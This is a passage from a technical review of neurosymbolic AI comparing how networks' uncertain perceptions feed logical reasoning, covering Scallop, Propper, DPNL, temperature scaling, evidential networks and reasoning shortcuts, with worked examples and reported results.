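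NeurASP does much the same for answer set programming. When the same features lead to several answer sets, it divides the probability of those features equally among them. To test how well rules can correct a network's mistakes, Yang and colleagues had a network read Sudoku boards from images. After training on only 15 boards, the network alone read 15 percent of the test boards without a mistake. This rose to 49 percent when NeurASP excluded readings that repeated a digit in a row, column or box, and to 71 percent when it also required the puzzle to have a solution. With 25 training boards, the network alone made no mistakes. Sudoku is an unusually favourable case, since its rules exclude almost every wrong reading. Yang and colleagues didn't compare NeurASP with a gate, which would have withheld doubtful digits and might have left some puzzles with more than one solution.

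Adding the probabilities of all combinations that give the same answer can also lead to a different answer from choosing the most probable combination. Suppose the task is to add two digits, and each is a 1 with probability 0.4, a 2 with probability 0.3 and a 3 with probability 0.3. The most probable combination is two 1s, at 0.16, which gives a sum of 2. But three combinations give a sum of 4 (1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 3 + 1), with a total probability of 0.33. The solver in Eiter and colleagues' pipeline picks the most probable combination, so it would return 2 here even if the gate had let every digit through.

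Scallop, another language for combining networks with logic, is a compromise that keeps only the $k$ most probable ways of reaching each conclusion, called proofs (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025, *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*). With $k = 3$, it would get the exact probabilities in the example above. With $k = 1$, it would give 0.16 to a sum of 2 and 0.12 to a sum of 4, and so rank the wrong sum higher.

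### Learning rules from uncertain detections

The same argument applies when the system has to learn the rules. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024) starts from Popper, a program that searches for logical rules that fit labelled examples. Popper proposes some rules, tests them, and uses the failures to narrow the search. For instance, if a rule wrongly accepts a negative example, any more general rule will accept it too, so Popper can skip those rules. It tests rules in Prolog, where every fact is either true or false, so someone must first choose a threshold for the object detector's scores.

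Their system, Propper, runs the tests in Scallop instead. A detection can enter as `0.7::vehicle(x)`, and a proposed rule gives each example a probability instead of a yes or no. Propper also tolerates a certain share of wrongly accepted examples, and it ranks rules by cross-entropy, which penalises a rule more when it gives the true label a lower probability. Hillerström and Burghouts found that using Scallop made a large difference, tolerating errors made a small one, and using cross-entropy made hardly any.

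In the first test, the systems had to learn the pattern "vehicle on bridge" from at most eight positive and eight negative satellite images. On the hardest version of the task, basic Popper scored zero with a detection threshold of 0.5. Propper did best, and noise-tolerant versions of Popper did about as well as a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier.

In the second test, the pattern was a person next to a car in everyday photographs. With eight positive and eight negative training images, Propper averaged an F1 score of 0.947 over five runs, compared with 0.668 for the support vector machine and 0.596 for Popper. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) In two of the five runs, Propper and Popper each learned a rule that tests for a person on a car. That rule scored 1.0 with Propper's probabilities and 0.72 with Popper's thresholded facts. This is the paper's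 best evidence that thresholding itself hurts performance, because only the treatment of the facts differed.

Some threshold might still have worked. Hillerström and Burghouts tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on the photographs, but not a separate threshold for each kind of object. For an easy subset of the satellite images, they picked a threshold by hand that removed almost all the noise. Propper also uses a threshold, because it has to turn each example's probability into a yes or no before it can narrow the search. It applies this threshold to the conclusion rather than to the individual facts. Labels are available for the conclusion, so Propper tries 15 values and keeps the one that classifies the most training examples correctly.

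A rule can also score well without making sense. In one run on the photographs, Propper learned a rule that requires a single object to be both a person and a car, and the rule still scored 0.88. The two tests cover only one pattern each, and the confidence scores come from object detectors rather than a plain softmax classifier. Propper's probabilities are also inexact. Its "or" adds two probabilities and caps the total at 1, so it treats two independent chances of 0.5 as a certainty, when the correct probability is 0.75. Propper still did well, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from keeping weak detections rather than from precise arithmetic.

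### Scallop against purely neural networks

Richards and colleagues tested whether a symbolic layer makes a system more dependable. For each task, they trained two systems with the same kind of network for perception. One passed the network's output to a Scallop program, and the other learned to produce the answer directly. Some tasks were to add handwritten digits or count how many were a 3 or a 4. In others, the program identified an object from attributes such as "has wheels", a leaf from its shape, margin and texture, or a spoken word from its phonemes. In Pathfinder, the system decided whether a line connected two dots.

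They measured the calibration of the final answers and the share of accuracy that each system lost in two situations. One was an attack, in which small changes to the input are designed to cause errors, and the other was ordinary corruption such as blur or fog. These are the results with $k = 3$, with the purely neural system first in each pair:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Lost to attack (%) | Lost to corruption (%) |
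|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4 / 98.6 | 0.012 / 0.012 | 8.0 / 4.5 | 37.8 / 20.0 |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3 / 96.3 | 0.345 / 0.030 | 99.1 / 10.4 | 58.4 / 47.9 |
| Count 3s and 4s among five | 97.5 / 98.1 | 0.021 / 0.017 | 31.4 / 9.0 | 27.8 / 14.5 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2 / 71.3 | 0.127 / 0.164 | 97.2 / 94.3 | 19.6 / 18.7 |
| Leaves | 86.3 / 81.8 | 0.066 / 0.075 | 60.0 / 70.5 | 30.2 / 29.7 |
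| Pathfinder | 72.6 / 73.4 | 0.036 / 0.038 | 71.3 / 99.0 | not reported |
| Spoken words | 86.2 / 84.8 | 0.047 / 0.084 | 66.4 / 86.9 | not reported |

The symbolic layer clearly helped with arithmetic and counting. The neural system had to learn addition from examples, and it mostly failed with five digits, partly because very high and very low sums are rare in the training data. The counting task is a fairer comparison because both systems were accurate. On that task, attacks reduced the Scallop system's accuracy by less than a third as much as the neural system's.

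On the other tasks, the symbolic layer helped little and often made results worse. It made object recognition less accurate and worse calibrated. Larger values of $k$ closed some of the gaps, and with $k = 15$ the speech system was slightly more accurate than its neural counterpart (87.7 percent against 86.2) but still less well calibrated. On Pathfinder, Richards and colleagues found that the network had learned to encode its answer by switching a single dot on or off in the same place in every image, instead of finding the real dots and lines.

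Even with digits, Scallop had a higher maximum calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst confidence bin. For the sum of two digits, it was 0.647, compared with 0.377 for the neural system. Richards and colleagues put this down to the fact that Scallop's outputs need not add up to 1. In the example with two digits that could each be 1, 2 or 3, the scores for all the possible sums add up to only 0.58 when $k = 1$. A designer who wants to put a threshold on the conclusion should therefore recalibrate Scallop's scores first.

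The study doesn't include a gate, but one of its results bears on whether the extra probabilities are useful. When Richards and colleagues ran systems trained with $k = 3$ or $k = 5$ at $k = 1$, accuracy on the sum of digits fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. For a plain sum, $k = 1$ gives the same answer as taking the top class for each digit, so the alternatives contributed almost nothing after training. One would expect this when the network rarely misclassifies a digit and the program has no further evidence, such as a parity code, for correcting the errors.

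The same laboratory later used ISED, a framework that can train a network through a program without differentiating the program, to identify aircraft from their attributes (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025, *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*). The resulting system was a little less accurate than an ordinary network on two sets of images (89.7 percent against 92.1, and 91.1 against 92.5), but the researchers could trace a wrong answer to the attribute the network had misclassified. A gated system would offer this advantage too, since it also reasons from named features.

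### The cost of considering everything

The most practical objection is that there are too many combinations. Two seven-digit numbers have 14 digits in total, so there are 100 trillion possible readings. Yang and colleagues describe NeurASP as a prototype that doesn't scale well because it lists answer sets one by one. On CLEVR, it took about sixty times as long as the gate when the detector was weak. DeepProbLog's circuits avoid listing every combination, but they can grow exponentially. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that exact inference of this kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They add that this is no reason to give up on the approach, because a good approximation is often enough.

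*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by skipping combinations that cannot change the answer. Its algorithm fixes one feature at a time and checks after each step whether the conclusion is already certain to be true or false. If so, it doesn't need to look at the remaining features. In the example of the car that stops for a red light (0.9) or a pedestrian (0.2), fixing the light as red makes "stop" certain. The overall probability of "stop" must therefore be between 0.9 and 1, before the algorithm has considered the pedestrian. The case with no red light adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, for an exact answer of 0.92.

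An approximate version stops early and returns the bounds it has reached. If an error of 0.05 is acceptable, it can stop when the bounds are 0.9 and 1 and return the midpoint, 0.95. The exact version solved sums of two seven-digit numbers, while ProbLog timed out on them. But for this test, Valentin and colleagues generated the digit probabilities at random instead of using a network.

This is a good reply to the objection about computing time. A gate also saves time by ignoring possibilities, but it doesn't measure how much probability it has ignored. The bounds do, although they only limit the error relative to the network's own probabilities. With the overconfident 3 from the parity example, they would converge on the wrong answer.

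### Features that go wrong together

Most of these systems also assume that the features are independent once the input is known, so that they can multiply the probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(c_i \mid x)$$

Softmax accounts for the fact that one digit can't be both a 3 and an 8. The independence assumption concerns separate features, and it can fail even when each feature's probability is perfectly calibrated. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light with a red and a green lamp. Suppose a photograph shows that exactly one lamp is on but is too blurred to tell which. The right probability for each lamp is then 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities as if the lamps were independent gives a 0.25 chance that both are on and a 0.25 chance that neither is, when the true probability of each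 outcome is zero. Adding a rule that the lamps are never on together removes the first error but leaves a probability of one third that neither is on.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can be dangerous when a system relies on a backup. Suppose two cameras each miss 10 percent of the pedestrians in front of them. If they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian 1 percent of the time. If fog causes all the failures and affects both cameras at once, both miss the pedestrian 10 percent of the time, and a system that assumed independence has underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

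Marra and colleagues reply that designers choose whether to assume independence, and that many systems do not assume it. Even in DeepProbLog, a designer can replace the two separate lamps with one random choice of which lamp is on, or add a fact for fog that affects both cameras. The languages can therefore express dependence, but the designer has to know which features fail together. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, point out that researchers usually test these systems on benchmarks with fixed programs, where nobody adds such facts.

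Researchers also disagree about what makes networks overconfident during training. Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) proved that training a network to satisfy a rule can make it overconfident if it treats features as independent. Such a network can be certain that the two lamps are never on together only if it gives one of them a probability of zero. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the problem to the training data instead. They built a version of the traffic light from images of handwritten 0s and 1s. When the training data included examples that broke the rule, the networks learned to read both lamps almost perfectly. Without those examples, they always concluded that both lamps were off. Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) reply that this test was too easy because its labels were enough to determine what each lamp was doing,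 and that networks that assume independence can still become confidently wrong when the labels are not enough.

A designer who starts with a network already trained on labelled features can largely ignore the dispute about training. The problem of the two cameras remains. To detect it, the designer would have to measure how often both cameras are wrong about the same scene, because checking each camera's calibration separately will not reveal it.

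## The case for replacing softmax with another measure of uncertainty

Gates and probabilistic inference both start from the network's probabilities, and both can fail when those probabilities are too high. Some researchers conclude that the designer should measure uncertainty another way. Softmax compares the known classes with one another, but a designer also needs to know how much evidence there is for any of them. In the card example, subtracting 10 from every logit removed most of the support for every card but left the confidence at 0.844.

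Softmax confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79. Multiplying them by three raises it to 0.995 without adding any information about the input. This is a problem far from the training data, where larger logits often don't mean better evidence.

### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. As long as the same units receive positive values, the network is a linear function of its input, $z = Vx + a$. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear function in each.

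If we multiply an input by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening, so softmax confidence approaches 1. If the logits in that region are $2\alpha$, 0 and 0, the confidence is 0.79 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.995 at $\alpha = 3$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 5$. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

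A gate can't reject all of these inputs, because far enough out their confidence exceeds any threshold below 1. Dividing all the logits by 2 doesn't help either, since an input twice as far out then gets the confidence the nearer one had before.

Hein and colleagues point out a significant limitation of the theorem. It doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and a photograph can't be multiplied by a thousand. It applies more directly to unbounded inputs, such as some sensor readings. We need measurements to know how often softmax is confidently wrong on real shifted images.

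The theorem also implies that much of the problem comes from the layers before the softmax. A radial basis function network also uses softmax, but it scores an input by its distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues show that this network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every training example.

Their own remedy keeps softmax and changes the training. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, which they make by shuffling the pixels of real images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. The loss pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on these images. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and trains on that point instead. This lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, with similar accuracy on the original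 task. It needs no extra labelled data, but the stronger version takes about as much computation as adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs designed to fool it.

A softmax network can therefore learn to signal that an input is foreign. The signal is still ambiguous, especially for yes-or-no features, where an output of 0.5 could mean either a borderline case or a foreign input.

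### Whether the exponential is to blame

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) make a weaker argument against softmax in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, where they write that the exponential inflates the probability of the predicted class. The formula doesn't cause overconfidence by itself, because softmax can output any set of positive probabilities that add up to 1. To output 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the network only has to produce the logarithms of those numbers as its logits.

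The usual training loss doesn't reward overconfidence either, at least on average. This loss, called log loss or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Suppose 70 percent of cards with a certain smudge are hearts and the rest are diamonds. The expected loss depends on the probability that the network gives to hearts:

| Probability given to hearts | Expected log loss |
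|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that only the true probabilities minimise expected log loss.

Softmax confidence can mislead because a network trains on a finite set of examples. Suppose the training set contains ten smudged cards, seven hearts and three diamonds. A network that can't tell them apart does best by giving hearts a probability of 0.7. A larger network might learn to recognise each card from stray specks of dirt, give its label a probability close to 1, and reduce the training loss almost to zero. It will be just as confident on new smudged cards but right at most 70 percent of the time, because the specks carry no information about the suit.

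Scaling the logits has the same effect. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling them up. Going from logits of 2, 0 and 0 to 6, 0 and 0 cuts the loss on a correctly classified example from 0.24 to 0.005.

Guo and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Late in training, a 110-layer network's log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent. In their experiments, deeper and wider networks were less well calibrated, and stronger penalties on large weights improved calibration, though they don't claim causation. LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9 percent on the same dataset, compared with 16.5 percent for a 110-layer network. Both used softmax, so the formula can't explain the difference.

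Overfitting may not fully explain poor calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, note that modern networks can overfit without losing accuracy, and that in simpler models calibration doesn't get steadily worse as the number of parameters grows. But if poor calibration comes from training rather than from softmax, a designer may be able to correct the probabilities after training, at least for inputs that resemble the training data.

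### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction is temperature scaling. If $T$ is the positive constant that divides the logits, the probabilities become

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. With $T = 2$, the logits of 4, 2 and 1 from the card example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence in the ten of hearts falls from 0.844 to 0.629.

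The designer chooses $T$ by minimising log loss on a fresh set of labelled examples, without retraining the network. The same loss that produced the overconfidence can correct it because fitting only one number leaves very little room for memorising individual examples. Mattei and Loureiro also describe the alternative of picking the temperature at which the mean confidence equals the accuracy.

This works well on data like the training data. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they reduced another network's ECE from 6.3 to 2.0 percent. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits a separate weight for every pair of classes, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5 percent because it overfitted the small validation set.

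Temperature scaling never changes which class comes first for a given input, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro proved that it is the only correction linear in the logits with this property. It can still reorder inputs, as in this invented example:

| Input | Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| B | 1.2, 0, −8 | 0.768 | 0.641 |

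Input A has two rival classes that both gain probability as the temperature rises, while B has only one serious rival. A gate that accepted only one of these predictions would switch from A to B. The new order may not be better, because the designer chose $T$ to improve the probabilities rather than the ranking. With only two classes, the order can't change, so temperature scaling could not have improved the ranking of Wu and Yu's yes-or-no relations for the robot arm.

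A different problem arises when a very accurate feature extractor makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and calibration pushes every confidence towards 1. A digit reader that is right 99.5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at or above 1 so that the method can't make the network more confident.

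Temperature scaling does not address the stronger argument against softmax, because no temperature can recover how large the logits were overall. Guo and colleagues also assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted to one deck of cards may be wrong for another.

### Counting the evidence

Evidential networks are meant to supply the missing information about how much evidence there is. Sensoy and colleagues remove the softmax layer and treat each output as an amount of evidence for its class, with a ReLU to prevent negative amounts. For $K$ classes with evidence $e_1, \dots, e_K$, they define

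$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. With no evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and all sets of class probabilities are equally likely. As evidence accumulates, $S$ grows, the distribution concentrates around the probabilities $p_k$, and the uncertainty $u$ falls from 1 towards 0.

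If we treat the card example's logits of 4, 2 and 1 as evidence, then $S = 10$, the ten of hearts has a probability of 0.5, and $u$ is 0.3. Subtracting 10 from each logit now removes all the evidence, so each card has a probability of one third and $u$ is 1.

The advantage is clearest when there are two different reasons for doubt. Suppose a network has to recognise one of ten digits:

| Evidence | $S$ | Highest probability | $u$ |
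|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 for a 3 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 20 for a 3 and 20 for an 8 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 40 for a 3 | 50 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The second and third rows have similar top probabilities but should be handled differently. In the third row, the network has plenty of evidence that the digit is a 3 or an 8, so the system could pass both through the gate and use the rules to choose between them. In the second row, the network has little evidence of any kind, and the system would do better to withhold the feature or take another picture.

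Sensoy and colleagues train the network on ordinary labelled data with a new loss. For each example, with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the main part is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[(y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The first term of the loss penalises wrong probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows. A further penalty for evidence supporting wrong classes is phased in over the first ten epochs. Losses based on logarithms produced excessive evidence and less stable results. Unlike some related methods, this one needs no examples of foreign inputs. Its main drawback is that an existing softmax network can't use it without being trained with the new loss.

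In one illustration, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotate a handwritten 1. A softmax network classifies it with high confidence as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees. The evidential network becomes much more uncertain after about 50 degrees. A designer would want this behaviour, and Cunnington and colleagues later tested an evidential network inside their rule learner.

However, the formula doesn't guarantee high uncertainty for every foreign input. The reasoning behind Hein and colleagues' theorem also applies to an evidential network built from ReLU units. Far from the training data, each output changes at a constant rate as the input moves further out. If any output is rising, the total evidence grows without limit and $u$ approaches zero. For foreign inputs, $u$ can be high only if training has led the network to produce little evidence for them.

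### What the uncertainty measures

Critics of evidential networks accept that the networks can detect foreign inputs but deny that $u$ measures a lack of knowledge, which should diminish as a network sees more data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trained several evidential networks on datasets of increasing size. Test accuracy improved, but the measured uncertainty hardly changed.

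Their explanation is that the loss gives the network a fixed target. For a large family of these methods, they proved that the ideal network outputs

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, p(k \mid x)$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\lambda$ is the weight that the designer gives to the penalty on evidence. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. Adding up the $\alpha_k$ gives $S = K + 1/\lambda$, so with ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the ideal network has $S = 20$ and $u = 0.5$ for every familiar input. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it has $S = 110$ and $u = 0.09$. A gate that requires $u$ to be below 0.2 would accept every familiar input in the second case and none in the first. Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss also leads to a fixed target, but without such a simple formula.

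Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential networks' uncertainty with a more direct measure. They drew 100 training sets from the same artificial source, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. If the networks disagree about an input, the data aren't enough to determine the answer. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no training data. Without a penalty on certainty, one type of evidential network became almost completely certain. With the penalty, its uncertainty was larger but depended on the penalty's weight, which Jürgens and colleagues describe as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole. The variation between networks is a reasonable standard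 for a method that is supposed to reflect limited data, though Jürgens and colleagues don't regard it as the one true measure of ignorance.

Defenders have since given the method a clearer theoretical basis. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence as imaginary observations that update a prior belief about the class probabilities. They show that, when $S$ is large, a standard measure of uncertainty about those probabilities is approximately $(K-1)/2S$, which is proportional to $u$. But this measure takes the trained network as given and leaves out doubt about whether training found the right one. Liu and colleagues agree with the critics that the uncertainty doesn't vanish even with unlimited data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, makes the same criticism.

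Some researchers now use evidential networks while accepting that their uncertainty estimates are only rough. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses clicks to estimate how relevant search results are, treats evidential uncertainty as a useful heuristic. It uses a penalty and stops training early to prevent the network from becoming completely certain.

This may be good enough for a gate with a tuned threshold, which mainly needs good ranking. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that detecting foreign inputs also requires only a ranking, which would explain why the methods do well at it. The criticism is more serious for a designer who wants to use $u$ itself in a calculation or set a threshold without labelled data.

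Shen and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement between networks and then training a single evidential network to imitate it. Their version trains several networks on different random subsets of the data. The final network runs as fast as any other single network, and its uncertainty does fall as the training set grows. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, methods of this type were better than standard evidential networks at detecting out-of-distribution images and at separating right predictions from wrong ones, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. However, the method requires training all the other networks first.

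### Distance from a typical prediction

A cheaper proposal keeps the trained softmax network and looks at its whole output instead of the largest probability. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, treat the ten probabilities for a digit as a point in ten-dimensional space. Their method has three steps:

1. For each class, average the softmax outputs of all the training examples that the network classified correctly. This average is the class's centroid.
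2. For each class, find the incorrect prediction that lies closest to the centroid, and use its distance as the threshold.
3. For a new input, measure the distance from its softmax output to the centroid of the predicted class. If it is beyond the threshold, answer "unknown".

This needs labelled examples but no retraining. The threshold is deliberately strict enough to exclude every known error. It is also fragile, because one confident mistake or wrong label can bring the threshold for a class close to zero. If the centroid stays the same, adding more examples can lower the threshold but cannot raise it.

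Sikar and colleagues therefore also tried a range of fixed thresholds, using a small convolutional network on MNIST handwritten digits and a much larger vision transformer on CIFAR-10 photographs. As they tightened the threshold from 0.8 to 0.05, the ratio of correct to incorrect predictions rose from 64:1 to 632:1 on MNIST and from 197:1 to 536:1 on CIFAR-10, so the error rates fell from 1.5 to 0.16 percent and from 0.5 to 0.19 percent. The strictest threshold rejected 8.2 percent of the MNIST images and 1.2 percent of the CIFAR-10 images. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the number of images matches the training sets, though the paper describes them as test results in one place and training results in another.

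They also gave the digit network inputs from other sources, converted to the same format as MNIST:

| Input | Accepted at 0.8 (%) | Accepted at 0.3 (%) | Accepted at 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100.0 | 97.2 | 91.8 |
| Digits from another dataset | 100.0 | 86.0 | 67.8 |
| Handwritten letters | 100.0 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.2 | 27.2 | 3.0 |

The strictest gate rejected nearly all the photographs, but it accepted more than a third of the letters and rejected about a third of the real digits from the other dataset. Some of the errors on letters are understandable, since a handwritten z can look just like a 2.

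Sikar and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary threshold on softmax confidence, but the two would probably give similar results, because the centroids lie very close to the points where one class has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. If a centroid were exactly at such a point, a prediction with confidence $p$ would be between $1.05(1-p)$ and $1.41(1-p)$ away for ten classes, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. A distance of 0.05 would then correspond to a confidence between 0.953 and 0.965. The largest probability in each real centroid is slightly below 1, but the strictest distance threshold is still roughly equivalent to a softmax threshold of 0.95.

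The distance contains a little more information than the confidence, because it is larger when all the remaining probability belongs to one other class. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear whether this helps. The method can't recover information that softmax has discarded, so a foreign input with a confidence of nearly 1 will lie close to a centroid and pass.

### Evidence theory and rules

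Evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, gives a reasoner one way to use a better measure of uncertainty. It assigns each statement a belief, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a plausibility, which is the share that doesn't contradict it. Evidential networks fit into this framework directly. With 40 units of evidence for a 3, the belief that the digit is a 3 is $40/50 = 0.8$, and the plausibility is 1, because the uncertain 0.2 might also belong to the 3. With 20 units each for a 3 and an 8, both digits have a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.6.

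*Neuro-LENS* (Murtas, Boeva and Tsiporkova) uses belief and plausibility at a later stage, to decide what a set of features implies. One task is to recognise abandoned luggage in surveillance video frames. A pretrained network finds the people and bags, another estimates how far away they are, and the system turns the results into yes-or-no attributes such as "contains a bag" or "nearest person more than 0.5 away".

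The system then learns from labelled images which attributes matter. If every training image with an attribute shows an abandoned bag, the attribute is a necessity condition for "abandoned". If at least one does, it is a possibility condition. In PETS2006, a set of images from a railway station, "abandoned" had two necessity conditions: that the nearest person is more than 0.5 away, and that the nearest person is more than 0.75 away. It had seven possibility conditions, five of which were also possibility conditions for "not abandoned". Belief is the fraction of a class's necessity conditions that an image meets, and plausibility is the fraction of its possibility conditions that the image meets.

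Suppose an image shows a bag with the nearest person 0.3 away and no overlap between them. The image meets only the five ambiguous conditions. The belief in "abandoned" is 0/2 and the plausibility is 5/7. For "not abandoned", which has four necessity and nine possibility conditions, the belief is 0/4 and the plausibility is 5/9. The image meets no necessity condition for either class, so the system answers "none of known". At a distance of 0.6, the image also meets one necessity condition for "abandoned", which is enough for the rule to apply.

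The rules misclassified no images in either dataset, averaged over 20 runs. On PETS2006, they found 76.7 percent of the abandoned bags and left 3.5 percent of all images undecided. On the smaller and more complex AVS2007, they found 50 percent of the bags and left 41 percent of images undecided. These results are encouraging for a cautious system, but the tests were small. AVS2007 has only 161 images, so each test set contained about 32, of which four or five showed an abandoned bag. The images also come from videos, so the training and test sets may well have included nearly identical frames.

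Neuro-LENS doesn't replace softmax confidence the way an evidential network does. Its "none of known" means that the attributes fail to settle the question. Possible detector errors aren't reflected in this answer, because the attributes enter the rules as plain facts with no score attached. If the detector overlooks a person standing next to a bag, the system can conclude with full belief that someone has abandoned it. Murtas and colleagues acknowledge that the detector's performance limits the whole system. Detection errors can also damage the rules during learning, since one training image with a wrongly measured distance can stop an attribute from counting as a necessity condition.

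They also tried the reverse arrangement, using the symbolic part to supply information to a network that predicts failures in Scania trucks. The symbolic part calculated a score for each truck from its technical specifications, and the network combined this with sensor readings. The score improved predictions of imminent failure when the network could learn how much weight to give it, but made no measurable difference for trucks operating normally. Belief was of little use here because hardly any specification guarantees that a truck will fail. Both tasks also required a set of labelled examples described by yes-or-no attributes. For the luggage task, the vision networks needed no further training.

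## The case that confidence cannot show what a learned concept means

Softmax confidence, evidential uncertainty and distance from a centroid all describe how a network responds to an input. None of them can rule out a reasoning shortcut, in which the answers are right but a concept doesn't mean what its name suggests. The risk arises when a system learns its concepts from the final answers alone, as DeepProbLog can. The network can then learn any interpretation of the concepts that makes the rules produce the right answers, and there may be several.

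### Two readings that fit equally well

Take the car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and suppose the training data record only whether it should stop. There are four kinds of scene:

| Scene | Label | Intended reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | neither | neither |
| Red light only | stop | red light | pedestrian |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian | red light |
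| Both | stop | both | both |

Training maximises the likelihood, which is the probability the whole system gives to the correct labels. A network that is certain of the intended reading gives every label in the table a probability of 1, and so does a network that is certain of the swapped reading. Both have a log-likelihood of 0, the highest possible value, so training favours neither. More data can't help, since the table already contains every combination. In their overview of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues (2026) state the general result that if the rules lead from different concepts to the same label, and the network is flexible enough, even unlimited data do not determine the concepts.

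The swap is only one of many shortcuts here. Three kinds of scene require the car to stop, and three combinations of concepts make it stop. A flexible network can match any of the three combinations to each kind of scene, so 3³ = 27 readings produce perfect labels, and only one of them is intended. In general, $M$ combinations with the same label multiply the number of readings by $M^M$.

A network with the swapped reading may output 0.99 for `red_light` whenever the input shows a pedestrian. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 then passes `red_light` to the reasoner as a fact. Recalibrating the system on its stop-or-go predictions doesn't help, because those predictions are already correct.

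Whether this matters depends on how the designer uses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that a shortcut is harmless if the only goal is accurate labels under the same rules, but becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts. In one of their examples, an ambulance gets a new rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. The shortcut also makes explanations wrong, since a car that stops for a pedestrian would report a red light as the reason.

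### Uncertainty from networks that disagree

One response is to accept that shortcuts will occur and lower the network's confidence in the concepts they affect. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements for such a system. It should be accurate and confident about concepts that shortcuts don't affect, and have low confidence in the others. It should still predict the task labels well. And it should not depend on concept labels, which are expensive to collect.

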